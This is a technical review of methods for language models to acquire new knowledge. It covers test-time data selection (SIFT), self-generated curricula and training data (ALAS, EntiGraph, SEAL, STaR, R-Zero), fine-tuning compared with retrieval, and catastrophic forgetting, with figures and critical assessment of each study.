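The passages nearest to a query may all contain the same information. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has. A search for the two nearest passages returned one with his age and one with his date of birth. The paper's method, SIFT, returned the passage with his age and another stating that he has five children.

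SIFT chooses passages that together leave as little uncertainty as possible about the answer. For a question $x^*$ and a set of passages $X$, it calculates this uncertainty as

$$\sigma_X^2(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - k_X(x^*)^\top (K_X + \lambda' I)^{-1} k_X(x^*)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two texts are by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector $k_X(x^*)$ contains each passage's similarity to the question. The matrix $K_X$ contains the passages' similarities to one another, which is why a passage that resembles one already chosen adds little. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda'$ balances relevance against variety, with larger values favouring relevance.

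Suppose the vectors had only two entries, one for age and one for children. The question about Jordan might be (0.8, 0.6), both passages about his age (1, 0), and the passage about his children (0, 1). With $\lambda'$ at 0.01, the uncertainty starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after the first age passage. Adding the second age passage would lower it only to 0.36, while adding the passage about his children would lower it to 0.01. A nearest-neighbour search would still choose the second age passage, because its similarity to the question is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the passage about his children.

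To test SIFT, the researchers fetched the 200 nearest passages for each of 1,812 test texts and had SIFT choose a passage for each of 50 training steps, with repeats allowed. For a small GPT-2, training on the nearest passages cut bits per byte to 78.3% of the original figure, and training on SIFT's choices cut it to 73.5%. SIFT's advantage was largest on descriptions of American medical research grants, where it reached 53.8%, compared with 84.9% for the nearest passages. It had no advantage on legal texts or on a set of maths exercises. Redundant training data can make the model worse, as training 50 times on the single nearest passage raised bits per byte to 133.3% of the original figure.

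Unlike the signals that loops use to find gaps, SIFT's uncertainty depends only on the vectors. It measures how well the passages cover the question and contains no information about what the language model already knows. It still correlated with the model's error after training, at about 0.4, and this was enough for Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues to use it to stop training early on questions where further steps were expected to help little.

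### Practice tasks for a target

For reasoning problems, a model may learn more from practising on similar problems than from reading about them. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) used SIFT to build a "test-time curriculum". They assembled a pool of about 265,000 tasks in maths, programming and general reasoning, each with a verifier. Given a set of target problems, SIFT selected about 1,000 tasks from the pool, using vectors from the model before it trained on them. The model then practised on these tasks with Group Relative Policy Optimization, making 16 attempts at each task in each of two passes, about 32,000 attempts in all.

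The researchers chose reinforcement learning because imitation worked badly at this scale. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions to the actual test problems, its accuracy fell almost to zero and took hundreds of training steps to start rising. Early on, it copied superficial habits from the solutions, such as repeatedly writing "Wait".

The main comparison was with a model that practised on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the same pool. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

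| Test | At the start | After random tasks | After selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| Average of all seven tests | 31.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 |

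In the headline result, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by a factor of 1.8, but this compares a model trained on the selected tasks with the starting model. Training on random tasks produced about 70% of the average gain, and searching for relevant ones added 4.4 points. With a newer 4-billion-weight model, random tasks did slightly better than selected ones on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. These differences are also uncertain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the reported scores are the best each model reached during training, which probably inflates the results for both methods.

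Contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems, could also explain part of the improvement. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed overlapping tasks from the pool. They also found and fixed a leak in a standard evaluation package, which was putting hidden test cases into the prompts of two programming tests. Contamination is less likely on LiveCodeBench v6, which contains only problems released after January 2025, and selection helped least there, by 1.3 points.

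Models that had practised on a curriculum for one target did much worse on unrelated tests, so a developer would want to discard the new weights afterwards or keep them only for that kind of work. The pool also limits what a search can find. On maths, the 4-billion-weight model scored 64.8% with a curriculum and 69.5% when it trained on the test problems themselves, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

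### ALAS and the open web

A loop that searches the web has a far larger pool, but nobody has prepared verifiers for it. Atreja (2025), in *ALAS*, describes a system for bringing a model up to date on a subject that has changed since its pre-training. A person supplies the subject and a budget, and the system then runs in rounds:

1. A language model with web access writes a curriculum. Each topic has a summary, prerequisites, learning objectives and a difficulty level.
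2. For each topic, a research agent searches for recent sources, preferring official documentation, and writes questions and answers with citations. A program removes near-duplicates and checks the format.
3. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains GPT-4.1 on these pairs, going through them one to three times.
4. The new model answers test questions, and another language model grades its answers against reference answers.
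5. For each question the model got wrong, direct preference optimization trains it to favour the reference answer over its own. This method learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.
6. The system tests the model again and revises the curriculum. Topics with accuracy below 90% get more work, and mastered topics lead to more advanced ones.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or when a round adds no more than about one percentage point. Each round starts from the latest accepted model, so the changes accumulate.

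The research agent and GPT-4.1 are different models, so this is partly one model preparing data for another. But GPT-4.1's mistakes determine what the agent looks for next, and the design would work equally well if one model did both jobs.

Atreja tested ALAS on three subjects. On 50 questions about Python 3.10 to 3.12, accuracy rose from about 15% to 90% in two rounds. On 40 questions about security flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025, it rose from 10% or less to about 85% in one round. The third subject was academic trends, for which the judge had no definitive answers to check against. After training, 8 of 10 answers were specific, whereas the original model's had been generic.

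Gains this large can't be due to chance, even with so few questions, but the test may have been too easy. The text describes test questions that are separate from the training questions, but the algorithm in the appendix tests the model on the questions it has just trained on. If the test reuses the questions from preference training, the model has already seen the answers. The starting score of 15% on Python is also oddly low. Version 3.12 came out in October 2023, a year and a half before the GPT-4.1 release that Atreja used, so the model should have known more about it. The judge may have marked down correct answers that differed from the reference.

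Atreja also reports that without web research, the model's training questions were superficial or wrong, and fine-tuning on them didn't improve its factual accuracy. This would be expected if the new information came from the web pages, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison. In one place it still has the placeholder "XX%" instead of a result. ALAS is best read as a detailed design with promising early results.

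Developers can apply the same idea to pre-training. A web crawler normally downloads pages indiscriminately, and filters later discard most of them. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, a crawler that uses a scoring model to estimate how useful pages would be for pre-training and visits the most promising addresses first. It reached over 95% of the performance of an idealised selection while crawling 21% of the addresses. As with FineWeb-Edu, though, one model chose the pages and a different model learned from them.

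### Training on found text or reading it in the prompt

According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), placing retrieved text in the prompt is the default way for businesses to answer questions about documents that a model's developer didn't train on. Training the model on that text is worth the extra effort only if it offers a benefit that prompting doesn't.

Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues tested several models with passages chosen by SIFT, either training them on the passages or putting as many as would fit in the prompt. The trained models predicted text at least as well as the prompted ones in every comparison, and more than 25% better on maths and code.

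Answering questions about new facts is a different test. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024 to write over 10,000 four-choice questions that require combining several facts. They tested three models with 7 billion weights that predated the events:

| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
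|---|---|
| No new information | 28% to 33% |
| Fine-tuning on the raw text | 32% to 39% |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 65% to 75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81% to 88% |

Training on a found page unchanged therefore taught the models little, while turning it into questions first seemed to help a great deal. But the last two rows are hard to compare, because the fine-tuned models had a special output layer for multiple-choice answers and had been trained on thousands of similar questions, while the models with retrieved passages were given only three examples. Some training and test questions probably also overlapped, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the former and GPT-4 the latter from the same short extracts. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of practice, the researchers would have needed to train the models with retrieved passages in the same format too. Earlier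 results are mixed. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one study in which fine-tuning on questions about recent news taught models little, and another in which fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together.

Which method costs less depends on how much text there is and how often people ask about it. The computation for reading a prompt grows with the square of its length, while the computation for training grows in proportion to the amount of text, so training compares better as the text gets longer. But test-time training must be repeated for every question. On an old graphics card, Zhou and colleagues needed about 13 seconds to adapt and test the smallest GPT-2 on each Wikipedia item, and 12 minutes for each book. A lasting update is trained once and used for all later questions. Atreja puts a fine-tuning run at tens of dollars, on top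 of the cost of the research. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) compares fine-tuning, retrieval and the two combined on cost per correct answer, which is a sensible way to weigh such different expenses.

Training is attractive mainly because it can give a model lasting knowledge, but a small update may not do so. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on sentences containing invented access codes, taking one step per sentence, then asked for each code without the sentence in the prompt. The models gave the right code a higher probability than before, but none produced it in any of 48 tests. A stronger update raised the smallest model's score to 35 out of 48, but reduced the number of checks it passed on unrelated questions from 141 to 14 out of 144. When a simple keyword search put the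 original sentence back in the prompt, the same model answered all 48 correctly.

This result is a reason to be cautious about bits per byte, since a model may predict a text better and still be unable to use the facts in it. It applies less to ALAS, which trains on many questions per topic. Retrieval can also fail. When Song and colleagues added misleading paraphrases to the stored sentences, the search never ranked the right sentence first.

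Correcting a mistake is easier outside the weights. In another test, a second sentence replaced an access code with a new one. After a training step, the model gave neither the old code nor the new one in any of 72 cases. With a memory that overwrote the old entry, it gave only the new code in 68 cases and both codes in four. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that knowledge in weights is hard to trace to its source. ALAS records the web address behind every training example, so a developer could identify everything that came from an unreliable or poisoned page. But deleting those examples wouldn't undo the training. A system that reads pages in the prompt will also repeat what a bad page claims, but only until someone removes the page.

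The comparison most relevant to acquisition loops, between training a model on the pages it finds and letting it read them when it answers, seems to be missing. Atreja writes that a good retrieval system could answer many of the questions used to test ALAS, though more slowly, but gives no scores for one. A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on the pages from a single search, let another copy read the same pages, and ask both the same questions after each of several rounds. Test-time curricula lack a similar comparison with a model that sees the selected tasks and their solutions in its prompt. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead compared their trained model with the original model reasoning at greater length. In programming and science, the trained model came close to the original's performance while using at most 8,000 tokens per answer, against 30,000 for the original.

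## How is a found document turned into lasting knowledge?

A model trained on a single copy of a document learns the wording but barely improves at answering questions about the content. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on short passages one at a time, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 33.5%. *Self-Tuning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the opening paragraphs of new Wikipedia pages and measured its perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and higher for a worse one. On pages about a mix of subjects, perplexity fell from 7.8 to 3.3, but the share of questions the model answered exactly rose only from 2.7% to 3.4%.

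Pre-training avoids this problem because well-known facts appear on many pages in many wordings. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) explains that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact before it reliably learns it. A model trained on a single statement also tends to learn the fact in only one direction. After training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", it may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse.

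### EntiGraph

One solution is to have a language model expand a few documents into a large, varied collection, and then continue pre-training on that. Yang, Band and colleagues call this synthetic continued pretraining. Their method, EntiGraph, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, the list might include "vector" and "linear space".
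2. A program picks two or three entities from the list. It gives the language model the document again and asks how these entities relate to each other in it.
3. The program repeats this for many pairs and triplets, and collects the answers.
4. A training program continues pre-training on the collected text. It mixes in some ordinary pre-training text, a technique called replay, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

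A short list of entities is enough for a great deal of text. Each of $n$ entities can pair with $n-1$ others, which gives $n(n-1)$ combinations, but this counts every pair twice, once from each side. The number of pairs is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

By the same reasoning, there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triplets. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, and one with 60 has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triplets. Each request names a different combination of entities, so the language model has to focus on something different in the document each time.

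The main test used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned them into 455 million tokens, or 350 for each original token. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Documents available when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | No | 39.5% |
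| Llama 3 8B, trained on the documents themselves | No | Below 39.5% |
| GPT-4, no extra training | No | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | Yes, through retrieval | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | Yes, through retrieval | 62.6% |

Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text added about the same number of points to accuracy, up to the full 455 million tokens. With simple paraphrases, accuracy rose more slowly and was already well behind at 38 million tokens, when the researchers stopped producing them.

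In his thesis, Zitong Yang gives a simple mathematical model of this growth. Suppose a document states that A relates to B and, elsewhere, that B relates to C. A model that only memorises what it reads learns those two relations but not the one between A and C. Text about A and C together makes the missing relation explicit. If each new text covers a random pair, the share of relations the model knows after $t$ texts is roughly

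$$\text{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the document states directly, and $C$ is the further share that can be derived from chains of stated relations. The sum runs over groups of missing relations, where group $k$ makes up a share $\mu(k)$ of them and new texts fill it in at rate $a_k$. The formula predicts that accuracy grows fast at first, then rises by an equal amount with each doubling of the new text over a long stretch, and finally plateaus. It fits the measured accuracies closely, but it has several adjustable parameters, so the fit is only modest evidence for the explanation.

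GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the gain could have come from GPT-4's knowledge. To check, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write the text instead. Accuracy was lower for every amount of text, but each doubling of the text still added as much as before, and with 334 million tokens the trained model still beat GPT-4's 51.3%. This suggests that most of the gain came from the documents. This setup is also much closer to a model preparing its own training data, since the two Llama models were about equally capable.

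The synthetic text contains some errors. The researchers checked 150 sentences by hand and judged just over half to be matters of interpretation. The documents supported 94% of the remaining factual sentences, but the model also trained on the unsupported ones.

### SEAL

People wrote EntiGraph's instructions, and nothing in the method checks whether the resulting text is the kind the model learns from best. SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains the model to write text that it learns well from. It has an inner loop, which tries out a piece of training text, and an outer loop, which improves the model's writing:

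1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit". In the main experiment, this is a list of the passage's implications.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and a grader compares its answers with reference answers.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the original model more likely to write self-edits like those that produced the best copies.

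The outer loop tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{e} P_\theta(e \mid C_i)\, r(e, \tau_i, \theta)$$

$C_i$ is one of $N$ passages, and $\tau_i$ is the set of questions about it. $P_\theta(e \mid C_i)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, writes the self-edit $e$ after reading the passage. The reward $r$ is 1 if training on the self-edit improves the answers and 0 otherwise. $J$ is therefore the average reward over all the passages and all the self-edits the model might write.

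The reward for a self-edit depends on the model's current weights, because text that helps one version of the model may not help the next. The system therefore has to write and test new self-edits in each round. Zweiger and colleagues found Group Relative Policy Optimization unstable for this training, so they used a simpler method that samples several self-edits, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them.

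### Learning facts with SEAL

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for two rounds. In each round it wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the system tested every self-edit three times, which made 750 inner updates. The model then trained on the best self-edit for each passage. A round took about six hours on two H100 processors. The final test used 200 new passages and 974 questions, and the model learned the passages either one at a time or all together:

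| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL leads the much stronger GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 points for single passages, or about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Its 4.4-point lead on all 200 passages is more convincing.

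A better prompt could have produced most of the improvement without reinforcement learning. The researchers tried five ways of asking for the self-edit and tested each on single passages:

| What the prompt asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
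| The passage rewritten in several ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

The headline result, 47.0%, is lower than the model's score before reinforcement learning when it was asked to rewrite the passage. Reinforcement learning may have partly just taught the model to write more. It still improved the results with every prompt, by 6 to 11 points for four of them and by 2.5 for the long list.

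Rewriting was the best prompt here but did poorly in the EntiGraph experiments, probably because the amount of text differed. A few rewordings of a paragraph add useful variety, but after millions of tokens of paraphrase there may be few new wordings left.

Scoring a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune and test a model, whereas checking a maths answer takes almost no time. The outer loop also needs questions and reference answers for each passage, which most web pages don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. After training, though, the model can write self-edits for new passages without any questions.

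### Learning puzzles with SEAL

The second experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Here the model writes a self-edit that specifies whether to add variations of the examples, such as rotated or resized grids, and sets the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which tokens to train on. The system then fine-tunes the model on the puzzle's examples and tests it on the new grid.

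The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing. They sampled 15 self-edits per training puzzle and reinforced the ones that led to a correct answer, which took two to three hours on one processor. The trained model then wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 72.5% of them led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its prompt.

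These percentages come from only 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the best hand-made settings. Those settings were the same for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good configuration and reused it. That would be useful, but it falls well short of working out how to learn each new task.

### Self-Tuning

EntiGraph and SEAL change the document so that the model can learn from it. Self-Tuning instead changes the model first, so that it learns more from plain text. It has three stages:

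1. The model trains on a set of practice documents, questions about them, and exercises made from their text. The exercises include filling in a missing name, finishing a sentence, judging whether a statement follows from the document, and reciting the document when given its topic.
2. The model trains on the new documents as plain text, while continuing to practise the questions from stage 1.
3. The model trains on the new documents alone.

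Ordinary language-processing software, not the model, makes the exercises by rule, despite what the method's name suggests. For example, the software finds a name and replaces it with a blank.

Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Tuning on Llama 2 7B with new Wikipedia biographies. The model gave the exact answer to 31.5% of questions, compared with 3.6% after ordinary continued pre-training and 11.6% with the best earlier method. Without this training but with the biography in its prompt, it gave the exact answer to 31.8%. Exact matching penalises correct answers in different words, so a looser measure of accuracy is also useful. By that measure, the model scored 37.3% after Self-Tuning and 55.2% with the biography in its prompt. When the practice documents were biographies and the new ones were about films, exact answers after Self-Tuning fell to 16.4%, still well above the 4.5% of the best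 earlier method.

### Forgetting

Each weight update can damage what the model learned from earlier updates, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An acquisition loop is especially prone to this because it keeps updating the same model. Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a sequence of eight passages, updating the model after each and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as updates accumulated but never collapsed. SEAL's training does nothing to discourage forgetting, because its reward covers only the current passage.

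In 2026, researchers tried to reduce forgetting with self-distillation, in which a model learns from itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a document that helps to answer it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimises

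$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the document, $y$ the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The loss is zero when seeing the document makes no difference. In practice, a variant that weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities worked better. Because the student practises on its own writing, the updates can leave most of its habits alone.

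*Unlocking LLMs' Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler, related method. The model writes questions about a document, answers each one with and without the document, and learns to prefer the answer it gave with the document.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had never seen. They used direct questions that named an event and indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, that required the same facts without mentioning the event.

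| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Training on a document can therefore work nearly as well as reading it, at least for about 200,000 tokens of factual text. In a second test, the model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse at each skill as soon as training moved on to the next, but self-distillation preserved all three. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also needs a model that is good at using documents in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight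 model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning learns the right things but stores them in the wrong place. They cite earlier studies, including *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), in which self-distillation harmed models' reasoning. Their alternative, grafting, fine-tunes an earlier version of the model, usually the base model from before post-training, and transfers the change to the finished one:

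$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{base, tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, scales the change down. The mask $\mathcal{M}$ removes the small part of the change that would most disturb the finished model's existing behaviour.

Wu and colleagues use a simplified model, with one component for old tasks and one for new tasks, to explain why it helps to fine-tune the version from before post-training. If the model sends a share $\varepsilon$ of each new-task input through the old component, training changes that component $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as much as the new one. If $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.05 before post-training to 0.3 afterwards, this ratio would rise from about 0.05 to 0.43, so fine-tuning the earlier version would do much less damage to performance on old tasks.

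To test grafting on facts, the researchers invented 1,125 of them, wrote each as a question and answer in eight ways, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model nearly all the facts but made it worse at competition maths. Self-distillation preserved its maths ability but taught it fewer facts. Grafting taught it nearly all the facts and left it at least as good at maths as before. But the training data also included 1,533 worked maths solutions, so the maths score doesn't measure forgetting alone.

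The small model probably put self-distillation at a disadvantage, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the method worked poorly at 3 billion weights. But grafting also beat self-distillation on hard maths problems with an 8-billion-weight model, and trained about ten times faster. The facts arrived in a single batch, so this experiment doesn't show how well grafting would work over the long series of updates that an acquisition loop would require.

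### Remembering a document and getting better at other tasks

Most of these results show that a model can remember what a document says, not that it has become more capable in general. Zitong Yang writes that EntiGraph, his own method, taught the model facts but didn't change its underlying capability, measured by how well it predicts general text.

Some of the experiments show wider gains, but these seem to come from practice at a task. Self-Tuning on biographies raised Llama 2 7B's score on a test of common sense from 53.4% to 66.0%. Ordinary continued pre-training on the same biographies left the score at 53.4%, so the exercises in Self-Tuning, some of them multiple-choice, are the likelier cause. SEAL's model also learned to write better training text for passages it had never seen. It learned this general skill from the reference answers used to score its self-edits.

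Skills may also need far less data than facts. In another experiment in the thesis, training a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 reasoning examples from Google's Gemini raised its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half the examples had wrong final answers. Yang concludes that the model could already reason and that the examples mainly taught it to write its reasoning out. Such examples couldn't help a model recall an unfamiliar company's history, because that information was never in its weights.

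The thesis's best evidence that a model can gain general ability from existing documents comes from Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. This method finds pairs of related documents in a pre-training collection, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trains a model to write the second from the first. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on the old and new text together. The method uses no stronger model. Yang compared the method with repeating the original documents for the same amount of computation, and with an ideal case that had 20 times as many different documents. On question-answering tests, a 3-billion-weight model trained with the method achieved about 43% of the ideal case's improvement over repetition, and a 6-billion-weight model achieved 58%. These models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens,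 over 2,000 times as much text as EntiGraph produced from its 265 documents.

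## Can a model learn from problems and solutions it writes itself?

A model can improve by training on its own solutions, even to problems it wrote itself, as long as some check can usually separate right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, programming and web search, small models have typically gained 5 to 15 percentage points on standard tests this way. Part of the gain comes from learning to present answers properly. There is much less evidence for tasks such as writing essays, where no program can check the result.

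### Self-written solutions

The simplest method starts with problems whose answers people already know. The model attempts each problem, often several times, and a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. A training program fine-tunes the model on the accepted attempts, and the improved model tries the problems again. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", introduced an influential version of this loop for step-by-step reasoning:

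1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asks again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the program stores it without the hint.
4. A training program fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

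Without the hints, the model would get no training signal from questions it couldn't solve, and the loop would stall once the model stopped solving new ones.

The filter in the second step amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the total expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log P(\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

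Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's reasoning, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so wrong attempts add nothing to the sum. Group Relative Policy Optimization, by contrast, also trains on wrong attempts.

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, it answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On addition problems with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds.

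The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning gets through whenever a guess is right. A random guess is right about one time in five on a five-choice question and half the time on a yes-or-no question. The model also has to solve some problems at the start, or it has nothing to train on in the first round.

Because people chose the questions and supplied the answers, STaR's training data were not self-acquired.

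### Self-written instructions

In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 write the tasks as well as the responses. They showed it eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and a response for each new instruction.

For classification tasks, the system prompted GPT-3 to write the label first and then the input. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, its examples tended to fall under one label. For instance, when prompted for examples of grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A program discarded instructions that closely resembled earlier ones and those that mentioned images or other things a text model couldn't handle.

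This produced about 82,000 examples, but nothing checked whether the responses were right. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were acceptable. In 54% of the examples, the instruction, input and response were all valid. Such data can still teach a model the general form of a good response, but teaching it mathematics requires a better way to tell which answers are right.

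### Proposers and solvers

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The two can be separate models or one model with two prompts. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of useful difficulty, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Self-play has worked very well in games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. No equivalent rules determine the answer to a newly written maths problem, so the system has to find it some other way.

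Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own answers as the referee. For each problem, the solver gives ten answers and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct. If $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The proposer gets the highest reward, 1, for problems on which half the solver's attempts agree ($p = 0.5$). The reward falls to $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ at $p = 0.75$ and to 0 at $p = 1$.

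A proposer could exploit this reward by writing one good problem over and over. To prevent that, the system groups similar problems in each batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. A problem with $p = 0.5$ would earn only 0.75 if its group made up a quarter of the batch.

Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
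2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. A program keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on these problems, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually justify aiming at 50% because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome peaks there. Huang and colleagues also cite a result in which this variance sets a minimum for the gap between the solver and an ideal one. But that argument concerns the share of correct answers, whereas R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers. A badly worded problem with two plausible readings can also split the answers evenly and earn the proposer the full reward.

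### Majority votes as labels

A majority vote makes a good label only if the model already leans towards the right answer. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability $q$. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

With $q = 0.6$, the terms for three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so about 68% of such labels are correct. With $q = 0.4$, only about 32% are. More votes widen this gap, to about 98% and 2% with 101 votes.

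Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so incorrect attempts tend to split the vote. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and six different wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer will usually get the most votes. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake in most attempts.

R-Zero's filter removes some of these failures. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the filter drops the problem as too easy. It also discards problems on which the vote is most reliable, because the solver has little to learn from them. In a test with a 4-billion-weight model, removing the filter lowered the average maths score from 49.1% to 47.4% and the average on more general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%.

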